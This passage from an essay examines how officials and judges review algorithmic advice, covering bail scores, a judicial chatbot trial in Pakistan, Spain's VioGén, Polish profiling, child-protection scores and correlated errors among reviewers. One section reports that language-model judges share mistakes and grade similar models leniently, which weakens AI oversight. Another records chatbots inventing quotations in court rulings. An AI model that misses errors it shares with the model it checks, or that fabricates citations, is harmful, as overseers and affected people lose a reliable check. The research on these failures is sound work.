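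The commissioners in Dane County erred less often on that side. When they departed from the recommendation, they were usually more lenient, and following the score would have been needlessly harsh. So the value of overrides varies with the court and the tool. But even in Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the recommendation made commissioners better at choosing when to reject it.

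Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang looked for differences between individual judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the three researchers studied 62 judges who set bail and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. The researchers then went through the case reports and collected facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had attacked an adult, and what a pretrial officer had recommended.

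The judges who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with an address in another state, though such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

Both groups looked beyond the score, but only the first looked at something informative. The benefits officer did what the first group did when she found the two months' wages in the woman's payslips. Rejecting the same score because she liked the woman's handwriting would also have been an override. A high override rate therefore shows that people are still deciding, but not whether they are correcting errors.

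### The case against unaided judges

Judges who disregard a machine's advice may not weigh all the other factors in a case. Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton (2001) gave British judges imaginary bail cases and found that a simple rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of them. Dhami later found the same pattern in two real courts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites the 2001 study as evidence that judges can act much like a simple algorithm.

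Judges may not realise how few factors they rely on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In American trademark disputes, judges apply tests with up to thirteen factors, but two of these seem to decide the outcome. A judge who decides this way is already applying a rule, so replacing her with a machine would not displace reflective judgment in Arendt's sense.

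Some judges also grant asylum far more often than others, even when courts assign the cases at random. And a judge's decision tends to differ from the one before it, as though the judge thought two strong claims in a row were unlikely.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated how much better a machine could do than judges. They trained an algorithm on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. To do this, they had to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges received cases at random, and some were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could use people released by lenient judges to stand in for similar people jailed by strict ones. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

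In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. An algorithm that merely imitated the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their usual standards without the distractions that affected them.

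These gains assume that judges follow the algorithm every time, which those in Virginia and Pennsylvania did not do. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges make such errors improved the results. Whether it should make every decision depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

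The simulation tested a very different machine from the one in the Dane County trial, where the score did worse than the commissioners, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Kleinberg's algorithm had learned complex patterns from the court's own past cases, while the Public Safety Assessment scores a short list of facts the same way in every county that uses it. Neither study shows that machines in general judge risk better or worse than judges do.

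### A chatbot for Pakistan's judges

Unlike a score, which covers one narrow question, generative AI can answer legal questions, summarise the evidence and draft the ruling. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial of such a system with 1,559 judges, about half of all trial judges in Pakistan. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024. Faster judges would therefore do a lot of good there.

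The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question it searches 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and it cites the passages it finds in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers assigned judges at random to one of three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six evening classes on how to use it, which included practice in checking its answers.
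- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT.

Judges who learned to use JudgeGPT sent it an average of about 212 prompts each, while those who took only the general course sent about 25. Unlike the risk scores, then, JudgeGPT was a tool that judges chose to use once they knew how.

Court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who took the special classes in the first round, in March 2024. The median district, with about 20% of its judges in those classes, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase of 6.3%.

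The effect is so large that each trained judge would have had to resolve about 30% more cases if no other judges worked faster. The estimate also rests on a single year of data after the training. But it held up when the researchers left out one region at a time, and trained judges did not report working longer hours.

### Would anyone have noticed bad advice?

Faster rulings are no improvement if judges have started signing whatever the chatbot writes. Mehmood and colleagues checked for a loss of quality in two ways and found none. First, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell very slightly. Second, they collected about 4,000 rulings from before and after the training and used a GPT model to compare pairs by the same judge. The model chose the later ruling in about 59% of pairs from trained judges and 42% of pairs from judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of pairs,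 and their combined verdict matched the model's 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

Neither measure would reliably reveal that a judge had accepted wrong advice. In a dispute over a field, for example, the buyer's only proof of payment might be a receipt on page 40 of the file, and the judge might adopt a JudgeGPT draft that omits it. If the draft is clear, well organised and based on real cases, a reader who sees only the ruling could prefer it to the judge's own earlier work. The buyer might appeal, but he might also lack the money or assume that the court had good reasons.

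An appeal also shows only that somebody objected. To learn whether the objections were right, researchers would need to know how often higher courts reverse the rulings, and Mehmood and colleagues expect that to take several years. The sample of rulings may also be biased, because the judges submitted them as part of their course and may have chosen work they were proud of.

Researchers could test for automation bias by planting errors in the chatbot's answers and counting how many the judges catch. The trial's main results include no such test, and planting errors in real cases would be hard to justify. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help courts resolve more cases, but very weak evidence about whether judges still examine what they sign.

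The chat records show part of what judges do. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to say and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, judges asked for something closer to the decision itself, such as which side should win, what the reasoning should be, or a whole order written with little input from them.

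Mehmood and colleagues call this last group "substantive AI delegation". But a judge who sends such a prompt delegates the decision only if she adopts the answer without examining it. She might ask which side should win before opening the file, or after reaching her own view in order to test it, and the prompt would look the same. The classes appear to have moved judges towards tasks in which they stayed in charge. Trained judges used the tool more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended questions, where it is more likely to invent an answer.

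### Two rulings withdrawn

In July 2025, Julien Neals, a US federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling that contained made-up quotations, and Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named people who had nothing to do with the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

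Both judges' staff, rather than the judges themselves, had asked a machine for advice, so the judges may not have known there was any to be careful about. A rule requiring judges to check AI output would not have helped unless it also required staff to tell them when they had used AI.

In both cases, the mistakes were corrected because lawyers for the parties noticed them and complained. The lawyers could do this because anyone can look up a quotation or a list of parties. It would be much harder to notice that a draft gave too little weight to a witness. Two cases can't show how common such failures are, and the failures that are discovered are likely to be the most obvious ones.

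### Do findings about scores apply to drafts?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on machines. They think the declining influence of Virginia's score should calm fears of automation bias, though they call for longer studies. Their conclusion is well supported for the scores that courts have used so far. Commissioners in Dane County had only minutes for each person, which gave them a strong reason to simply follow the recommendation, but they still rejected it in about a quarter of the cases in which they saw it.

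But those scores were not very accurate, which may be why judges didn't come to depend on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, given one random defendant who got into trouble and one who did not, six common scores for bail decisions ranked the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges who resist a mediocre tool might still defer to one that is usually right, as the benefits officer did.

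A score also leaves the work of deciding to the judge. The commissioner who ignored the printout lost nothing, since she still had the police statement and the two lawyers in front of her and did not have to write a long explanation. But a judge who rejects a drafted ruling has to write another. If she has 143 pending cases, the average in the Pakistani trial, she has a strong reason to find the draft acceptable.

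A draft may also influence a judge who reads it carefully, because it selects and orders the facts and supplies reasons she might not have thought of herself. Unlike a score of 5, it can leave out a piece of evidence such as a receipt. But a draft also gives her written reasons to check, whereas a number gives her almost nothing. If JudgeGPT cites a case, she can open the footnote and see whether the case supports the point. Whether drafts make judges more or less careful is therefore an open question, and the answer probably depends on how much time they have.

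Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately left out research on AI that generates documents, so their conclusion does not cover JudgeGPT or the withdrawn American rulings. Their evidence also comes overwhelmingly from American courts, where a defence lawyer is often present to object. It gives good reason to doubt that judges automatically obey machines, but much less reason to trust that a busy judge will find the mistake in a well-written draft.

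## What do officials do when a machine advises them?

Spanish police have accepted a machine's advice far more often than the American judges did. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a program called VioGén rates her risk of another attack, and officers keep its rating in about 95% of cases. Clerks in Polish job centres were also reluctant to overrule a computer. In both places the official made the final decision, as the officer in the benefits agency did.

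### VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* describes how an officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The program weights the answers and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. A woman rated at extreme risk gets round-the-clock protection, while one rated at low risk gets mainly follow-up calls.

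Officials still quoted the 95% figure in 2024, but it may be old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes it to a 2014 study. The article says officers can raise a rating by hand but mentions no way to lower one. If they can't lower it, an officer who thinks a rating is too high will be counted as agreeing with it.

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack and that he regularly punched and kicked her. The VioGén program rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told The New York Times that the police never interviewed them. The police could have gathered information the program didn't have,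 but only by doing more work after it had rated her risk.

A judge is supposed to provide a second check. In 2016 a judge in Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record, although she came to court with a swollen black eye. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly and to protect her.

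Such cases show how agreement can go wrong, but not how often. The New York Times analysed a judicial agency's reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after VioGén had assessed them. The program had rated 55 of the 98 (56%) at negligible or low risk. Among women with active cases in 2024, about 83% had a rating that meant little risk. The women who died were less likely than the others to have had a low rating, which suggests that the ratings contained some information about risk. The comparison is crude because the killings happened over many years and the program changed in that time.

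The ministry objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It also credits VioGén with helping reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. Nobody can tell from these figures how many women a more attentive officer would have saved, or how much of the fall the program caused.

The ministry has tried to correct underestimates by changing the formula. In March 2019 it added a second calculation that estimates the risk of a killing and can raise the rating automatically. The number of high ratings almost doubled, according to the psychologist in charge of the program. By 2024 the police also had to reassess each woman within 90 days, and the ministry was considering AI that would gather data from more sources. The ministry had still not allowed an outside audit. A campaign group investigated the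 program without the ministry's help, and the resulting report, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, recommends that officers justify each score in writing.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the program gave a score from 0 to 8 to each of 24 pieces of information about a person, such as age, disability and knowledge of languages. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, where they could apply for very little.

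The program was supposed to advise the clerk, who would make the final decision. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff said it was useless in their everyday work. Yet *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were reluctant to override a program they criticised. Their reluctance does not fit well with the common explanation that officials defer to machines because they trust them too much.

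Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point instead to government policy and how job centres were organised. Niklas reports that one obstacle was the rules, which made it difficult to change a person's profile. People given the wrong profile could not easily get it changed either, because profiling took away their right of appeal, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

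Some clerks found ways around the program without openly correcting it. Niklas describes clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker, others who treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person. One interview question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 fixed answers, so a clerk who wanted a different profile might have picked a different answer. In a count of overrides, she would appear to have agreed with the machine, even though she had chosen the result herself.

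The clerks had reason to be critical. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that the program used unreliable data and that its designers had fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. But it was a campaign by a digital rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, that helped end profiling, by persuading Poland's human rights commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional Court. The court ruled in 2018 that the law behind profiling violated the constitution, and the government dropped the program the following year.

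### Why an agreement rate proves little

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 40 of them wrong. One officer reads the files carefully and overrides 50 decisions. She corrects 30 mistakes and turns 20 right decisions into wrong ones. Ten of the system's mistakes remain, so with her 20 there are now 30 wrong decisions.

Her colleague overrides 50 decisions at random. Only 4% of the system's decisions are wrong, so he can expect to correct about two mistakes and replace about 48 right decisions with wrong ones. That leaves about 86 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as if he had overridden none.

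| Reviewer | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| Reads the files | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 95% |
| Overrides at random | 50 | about 2 | about 48 | about 86 | 95% |

If a reviewer overrides *n* decisions and *c* of those overrides correct a mistake, 40 + *n* − 2*c* decisions remain wrong. Overriding therefore reduces mistakes only when more than half of the overrides are right. A perfect reviewer would override only the 40 wrong decisions and agree with the system 96% of the time, so we should hope for a high agreement rate when a system is very accurate.

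An agreement rate reveals a problem if it is higher than the system's accuracy. If the system got 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, an officer who agreed with it 950 times would have accepted at least 150 mistakes.

The calculation is harder for VioGén. A low rating can be reasonable even if the woman is later attacked, because a small risk is still a risk. The New York Times reports that about 14% of women rated at low risk, and 8% of those at negligible risk, have reported further harm. An officer could also be right to make many overrides that turn out to be unnecessary, because raising a rating needlessly uses up police time, whereas failing to raise it may lead to a woman's death. To judge the Spanish police, we would need to know which ratings they raised and what happened to the women whose ratings they left unchanged.

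### Three experiments in the Netherlands

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments that set a machine's advice against other evidence and counted how often people sided with the machine. Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a Dutch high school and had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

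Half the participants learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half learned that human consultants had. If people defer to machines more than to other people, more of the first group should have dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

None of the three studies found that people were clearly more likely to follow the algorithm's score than the consultants'. In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants'. The second study, with 904 participants, found a similarly small difference. In the third, 1,345 civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm (4.8%) than the consultants (8.6%).

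This is good evidence against the idea that people automatically obey a number because a computer produced it. It is weaker evidence that officials review a machine's advice well. Participants read that the scores were 95% accurate, and most still preferred the written evaluation. If the accuracy claim had been true, many of those overrides would have been mistakes. Participants also had the written evaluation beside the score in the same table, whereas the police officer in Hemid's case would have had to knock on the neighbours' doors. The experiments did not test whether people look for evidence they have not been given.

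Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence. In the second study, they gave some participants a version in which the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typically Dutch one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. The difference is barely statistically significant, and only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction. People may thus use a machine's advice to support a prejudice, but the gap was no larger with the algorithm's advice than with the human consultants'.

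The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name 5% of the time and the one with the Dutch name 8.3% of the time. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials using an algorithm wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but they acknowledge that people answering a survey from a government-linked panel may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Either way, the evidence for selective adherence in these experiments is mixed.

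### When a score helps people look elsewhere

Child protection workers in the United States face a harder version of the school board's task. They can't visit every family, so when a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports that a child may be being abused or neglected, they have to decide within minutes whether to send an investigator.

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused the county's tool to show workers some wrongly calculated risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This counts against the claim in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are bad at knowing when to override, at least for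 workers who can compare the score with other information.

The largest trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a randomly assigned group of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new report. About 170 workers took part, so the results do not depend on the habits of one or two people, as those of the Wisconsin bail trial may.

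Children did better when workers could see the score. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13. A fall this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect, so this result is only suggestive by itself. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, narrowly passing the usual 5% threshold. The number of new reports about the same children did not change significantly, though Grimon and Mills consider such reports a poor measure of harm.

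The workers achieved this without following the score's apparent recommendation. They investigated about 30% of the children with or without the score, and the workers who had it did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Someone who looked only at how often decisions matched scores would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

However, the workers chose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and 6% when it had not. The children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, which suggests the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

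Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the new report added. The teams' notes offer some support for this. With the score available, workers were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody arrangements, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that distinguish current events from old ones. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, including those in which workers had noted that they were unsure. This evidence about how the score helped is only suggestive, because the trial randomised access to the score but not how workers used it.

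Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did not clearly outperform the workers who had the score. Following it would also have meant investigating more Hispanic children and more children from poor families than the workers did. The algorithm never decided a case alone, so this estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two real groups.

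### What the workers say to each other

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied recordings of 41 team meetings in Douglas, another Colorado county. The county had recently introduced a similar score and let randomly selected teams see it. The meetings covered 207 reports, and workers spent about twelve minutes on each. They discussed the case and reached a first view before looking at the score.

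When the score agreed with their decision, workers moved on. One explained, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its view. Workers called scores near the middle of the scale useless. When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually looked for a reason to discount it.

Some of these reasons were sound. Workers pointed out that the tool did not take the current report into account, so it could give a low score to a child with a fresh injury and no history. Others were based on mistakes about the tool. Workers speculated that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, though the tool did not use criminal records.

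This resembles selective adherence, but the workers had formed their beliefs about a particular family by discussing the evidence, which is very different from acting on a stereotype about Moroccans. The danger is that when the team and the score are wrong in the same direction, the score will make the team more confident.

A score changed the team's decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker returned to the child's unexplained cuts and persuaded the others to reconsider. In the other, the team had planned no further action on possible sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable enough to contact the colleagues handling that case. In both cases, the machine was assisting the workers, because they examined the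 question again instead of just adopting the number. Eiermann and colleagues do not report whether the changed decisions were right.

The workers knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful. The recordings were also made soon after the score was introduced, when workers had had little time to get used to it. Spanish police were sceptical of VioGén at first too, according to The New York Times, before it became part of their routine.

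### What separates review from passive agreement?

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking and too little to the conditions in which officials work, which she groups under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The contrast between Spain and Colorado supports her argument, but none of the studies above randomly assigned some officials to have more time, a lighter workload, protection from blame or extra information. The claims below about these conditions are therefore conjectures, some better supported than others.

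Having information that the machine lacks seems to matter most. Child protection workers had the new report and knew that the score ignored it. A Spanish officer who fills in VioGén's questionnaire has already entered much of what he knows, so he has little reason to reach a different answer unless he investigates further. Grimon and Mills suggest that an agency may benefit from keeping some information out of a tool, so that workers know what they have to contribute. Their trial fits this idea but did not test it, because every team had both the report and several colleagues to discuss it with.

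Lack of time can't fully explain passive agreement, though it is a plausible cause. In some parts of Spain, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women, while the teams in Douglas County could spend twelve minutes discussing one report. But the commissioners in Wisconsin rejected many recommendations in hearings that lasted only minutes, where two lawyers presented the arguments. Time may matter mainly when an official has to find the evidence herself.

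Officials may agree with a program they doubt because they fear blame. An officer who raises a woman's rating has to justify spending scarce police time on her, while one who keeps a low rating can point to the program if something goes wrong. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, expects the human to take the blame anyway. She told The New York Times that when the system fails, people call it "a human error that they aren't monitoring properly". In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". But workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores even when they had to ask a supervisor first, so requiring approval does not always prevent disagreement. Its effect probably depends on whether the supervisor reads the case or only the score.

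Agudo recommends that officials state their own decision before they see the machine's. The Douglas County teams worked roughly this way, and they kept their independence but rarely learned anything from the score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, workers heard the new report, looked at the score and then deliberated, and the children benefited. The two counties used different versions of the tool, and the Douglas study did not measure what happened to the children, so the order may have had nothing to do with the benefit. An agency could test this by randomly assigning teams to see the score before or after their discussion and comparing how the children fare.

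## When does handing over a decision stop errors from being found?

When an official accepts a wrong decision from a machine, somebody else may still catch the error. For this, institutions usually rely on reviewers who don't simply repeat the first decision, affected people who can complain, someone with the power to reverse the decision, and a record that outsiders can read.

Suppose an appeal officer does read the payslips of the woman who lost her benefits because of late wages. If he can only recommend a change, the agency can ignore him. If he restores her payments and writes down why, an auditor who later reads fifty such notes may realise that the system misreads late wages everywhere. Without the notes, the system will keep making the same mistake with other people.

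### Five reviewers

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five people review each case, each is wrong 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. This happens when at least three reviewers err on the same case. There are ten ways for exactly three to err, each with a probability of 0.2³ × 0.8², for a total of about 5.1%. The chance that four or all five err accounts for the rest.

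If all five instead learned the job from the same faulty manual and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the agency could dismiss four of them without losing accuracy. If they share one judgment in half the cases and decide independently in the other half, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time.

| How the reviewers err | Wrong majority with five reviewers | Wrong majority with nine reviewers |
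|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Together in half of the cases | 12.9% | 11.0% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But the majority on the panel that shares half of its judgments will be wrong at least 10% of the time, however many reviewers the agency hires.

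Statisticians sometimes express this as the number of independent reviewers a panel is worth. If *r* is the average correlation between two reviewers' mistakes, *n* reviewers are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The panel that shares half of its judgments has an *r* of 0.5, so its five members are worth about 1.7 independent reviewers. If five reviewers sign a decision, we need to know *r* to tell how much the other four signatures add to the first.

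### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Developers often ask several language models to vote on whether an answer is good, hoping the models will correct each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about how two sentences are related, such as whether one contradicts the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike.

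Some of these mistakes may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found the same pattern on exam questions with agreed answers. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since people also find some wrong answers more tempting than others.

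More worryingly, models share more of their mistakes as they become more accurate, even when different companies built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this trend among 130 models. The trend appears in newer models too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model becomes less likely to catch those that remain.

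Shared mistakes matter most when one model grades another, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others, without showing the judges the solutions. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers could not make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

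A company that has one model write software and another check it may have less protection than it thinks. If both models overlook the same kind of security hole, the second will report no problem, just as it would for safe code.

Correlated errors also make it harder for people to escape a bad decision by going elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the companies had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but any who were suitable had little chance of finding a company that judged them differently.

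### People share mistakes too

Human reviewers often come from similar backgrounds and learn from the same textbooks, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that correlated errors can also limit how well human groups perform. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, about twice the estimate for the nine models. This comparison favours people, though, because the majority's answer counted as correct, so a mistake that most people made would not have been counted as a mistake.

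Combining people with machines might be a better reply, since the two tend to get different questions wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have been right 78% of the time.

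Nobody knows that in advance. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing, based mainly on how confident the people and the model were. On average, these did slightly worse than always using the better of the two.

Other studies have had more success by sending people only the cases the AI was unsure about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a fact-checking task in which people were right on 71.3% of these cases and the AI on 60.5%. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that combinations did better on unsure cases than people or AI alone. Combining people and AI can therefore beat either alone, but the gains so far are small, and they depend on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because people never see the cases it is sure about.

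Independent reviewers are also useful only if they don't make too many mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Plurality and independence

Plurality, in Arendt's sense, can make people's errors more independent. A retired midwife and a bus driver know different things about their town's hospital, so they are unlikely to overlook the same problem. Nine accountants have more similar knowledge, so they might all forget to consider when the last bus leaves.

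But independence is a statistical property, and reviewers can have it without talking to each other. Five people in separate rooms may be independent, and so may five machines with unrelated faults. The machines could be excellent at catching mistakes even if no one judged anything together.

Talking can even reduce independence, because a confident speaker may persuade everyone to make the same mistake, but a good reason can spread the same way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, then to choose again after reading a debate between two AI systems. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise among people who instead exchanged messages with a single system arguing for one claim. Weaker AI models that judged the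 debates mostly showed no comparable improvement.

The people who read the debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, so hearing both sides does not guarantee a correct judgment. Who deliberates also seems to matter. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted it. Carro and colleagues found the reverse in diverse panels. A group that deliberates may therefore need diverse members even more than one that only votes.

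Independence and plurality also apply to different questions. Counting errors requires a right answer to compare decisions with. Independent measurements would help the council find out how long the journey to the next hospital takes, but they could not settle whether that is too long. To judge that, the council still needs to hear from people who would make the journey.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

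Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed and on benefits. She correctly reported no income for those thirteen fortnights. The system counted her as earning A$1,000 in each of them, and if she could not prove otherwise, she received a demand for repayment. Some demands concerned benefits from 2010, so people had to find payslips several years old. Others could not respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

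In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme, that the law would have to change. The proposal that ministers approved that March did not mention averaging. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

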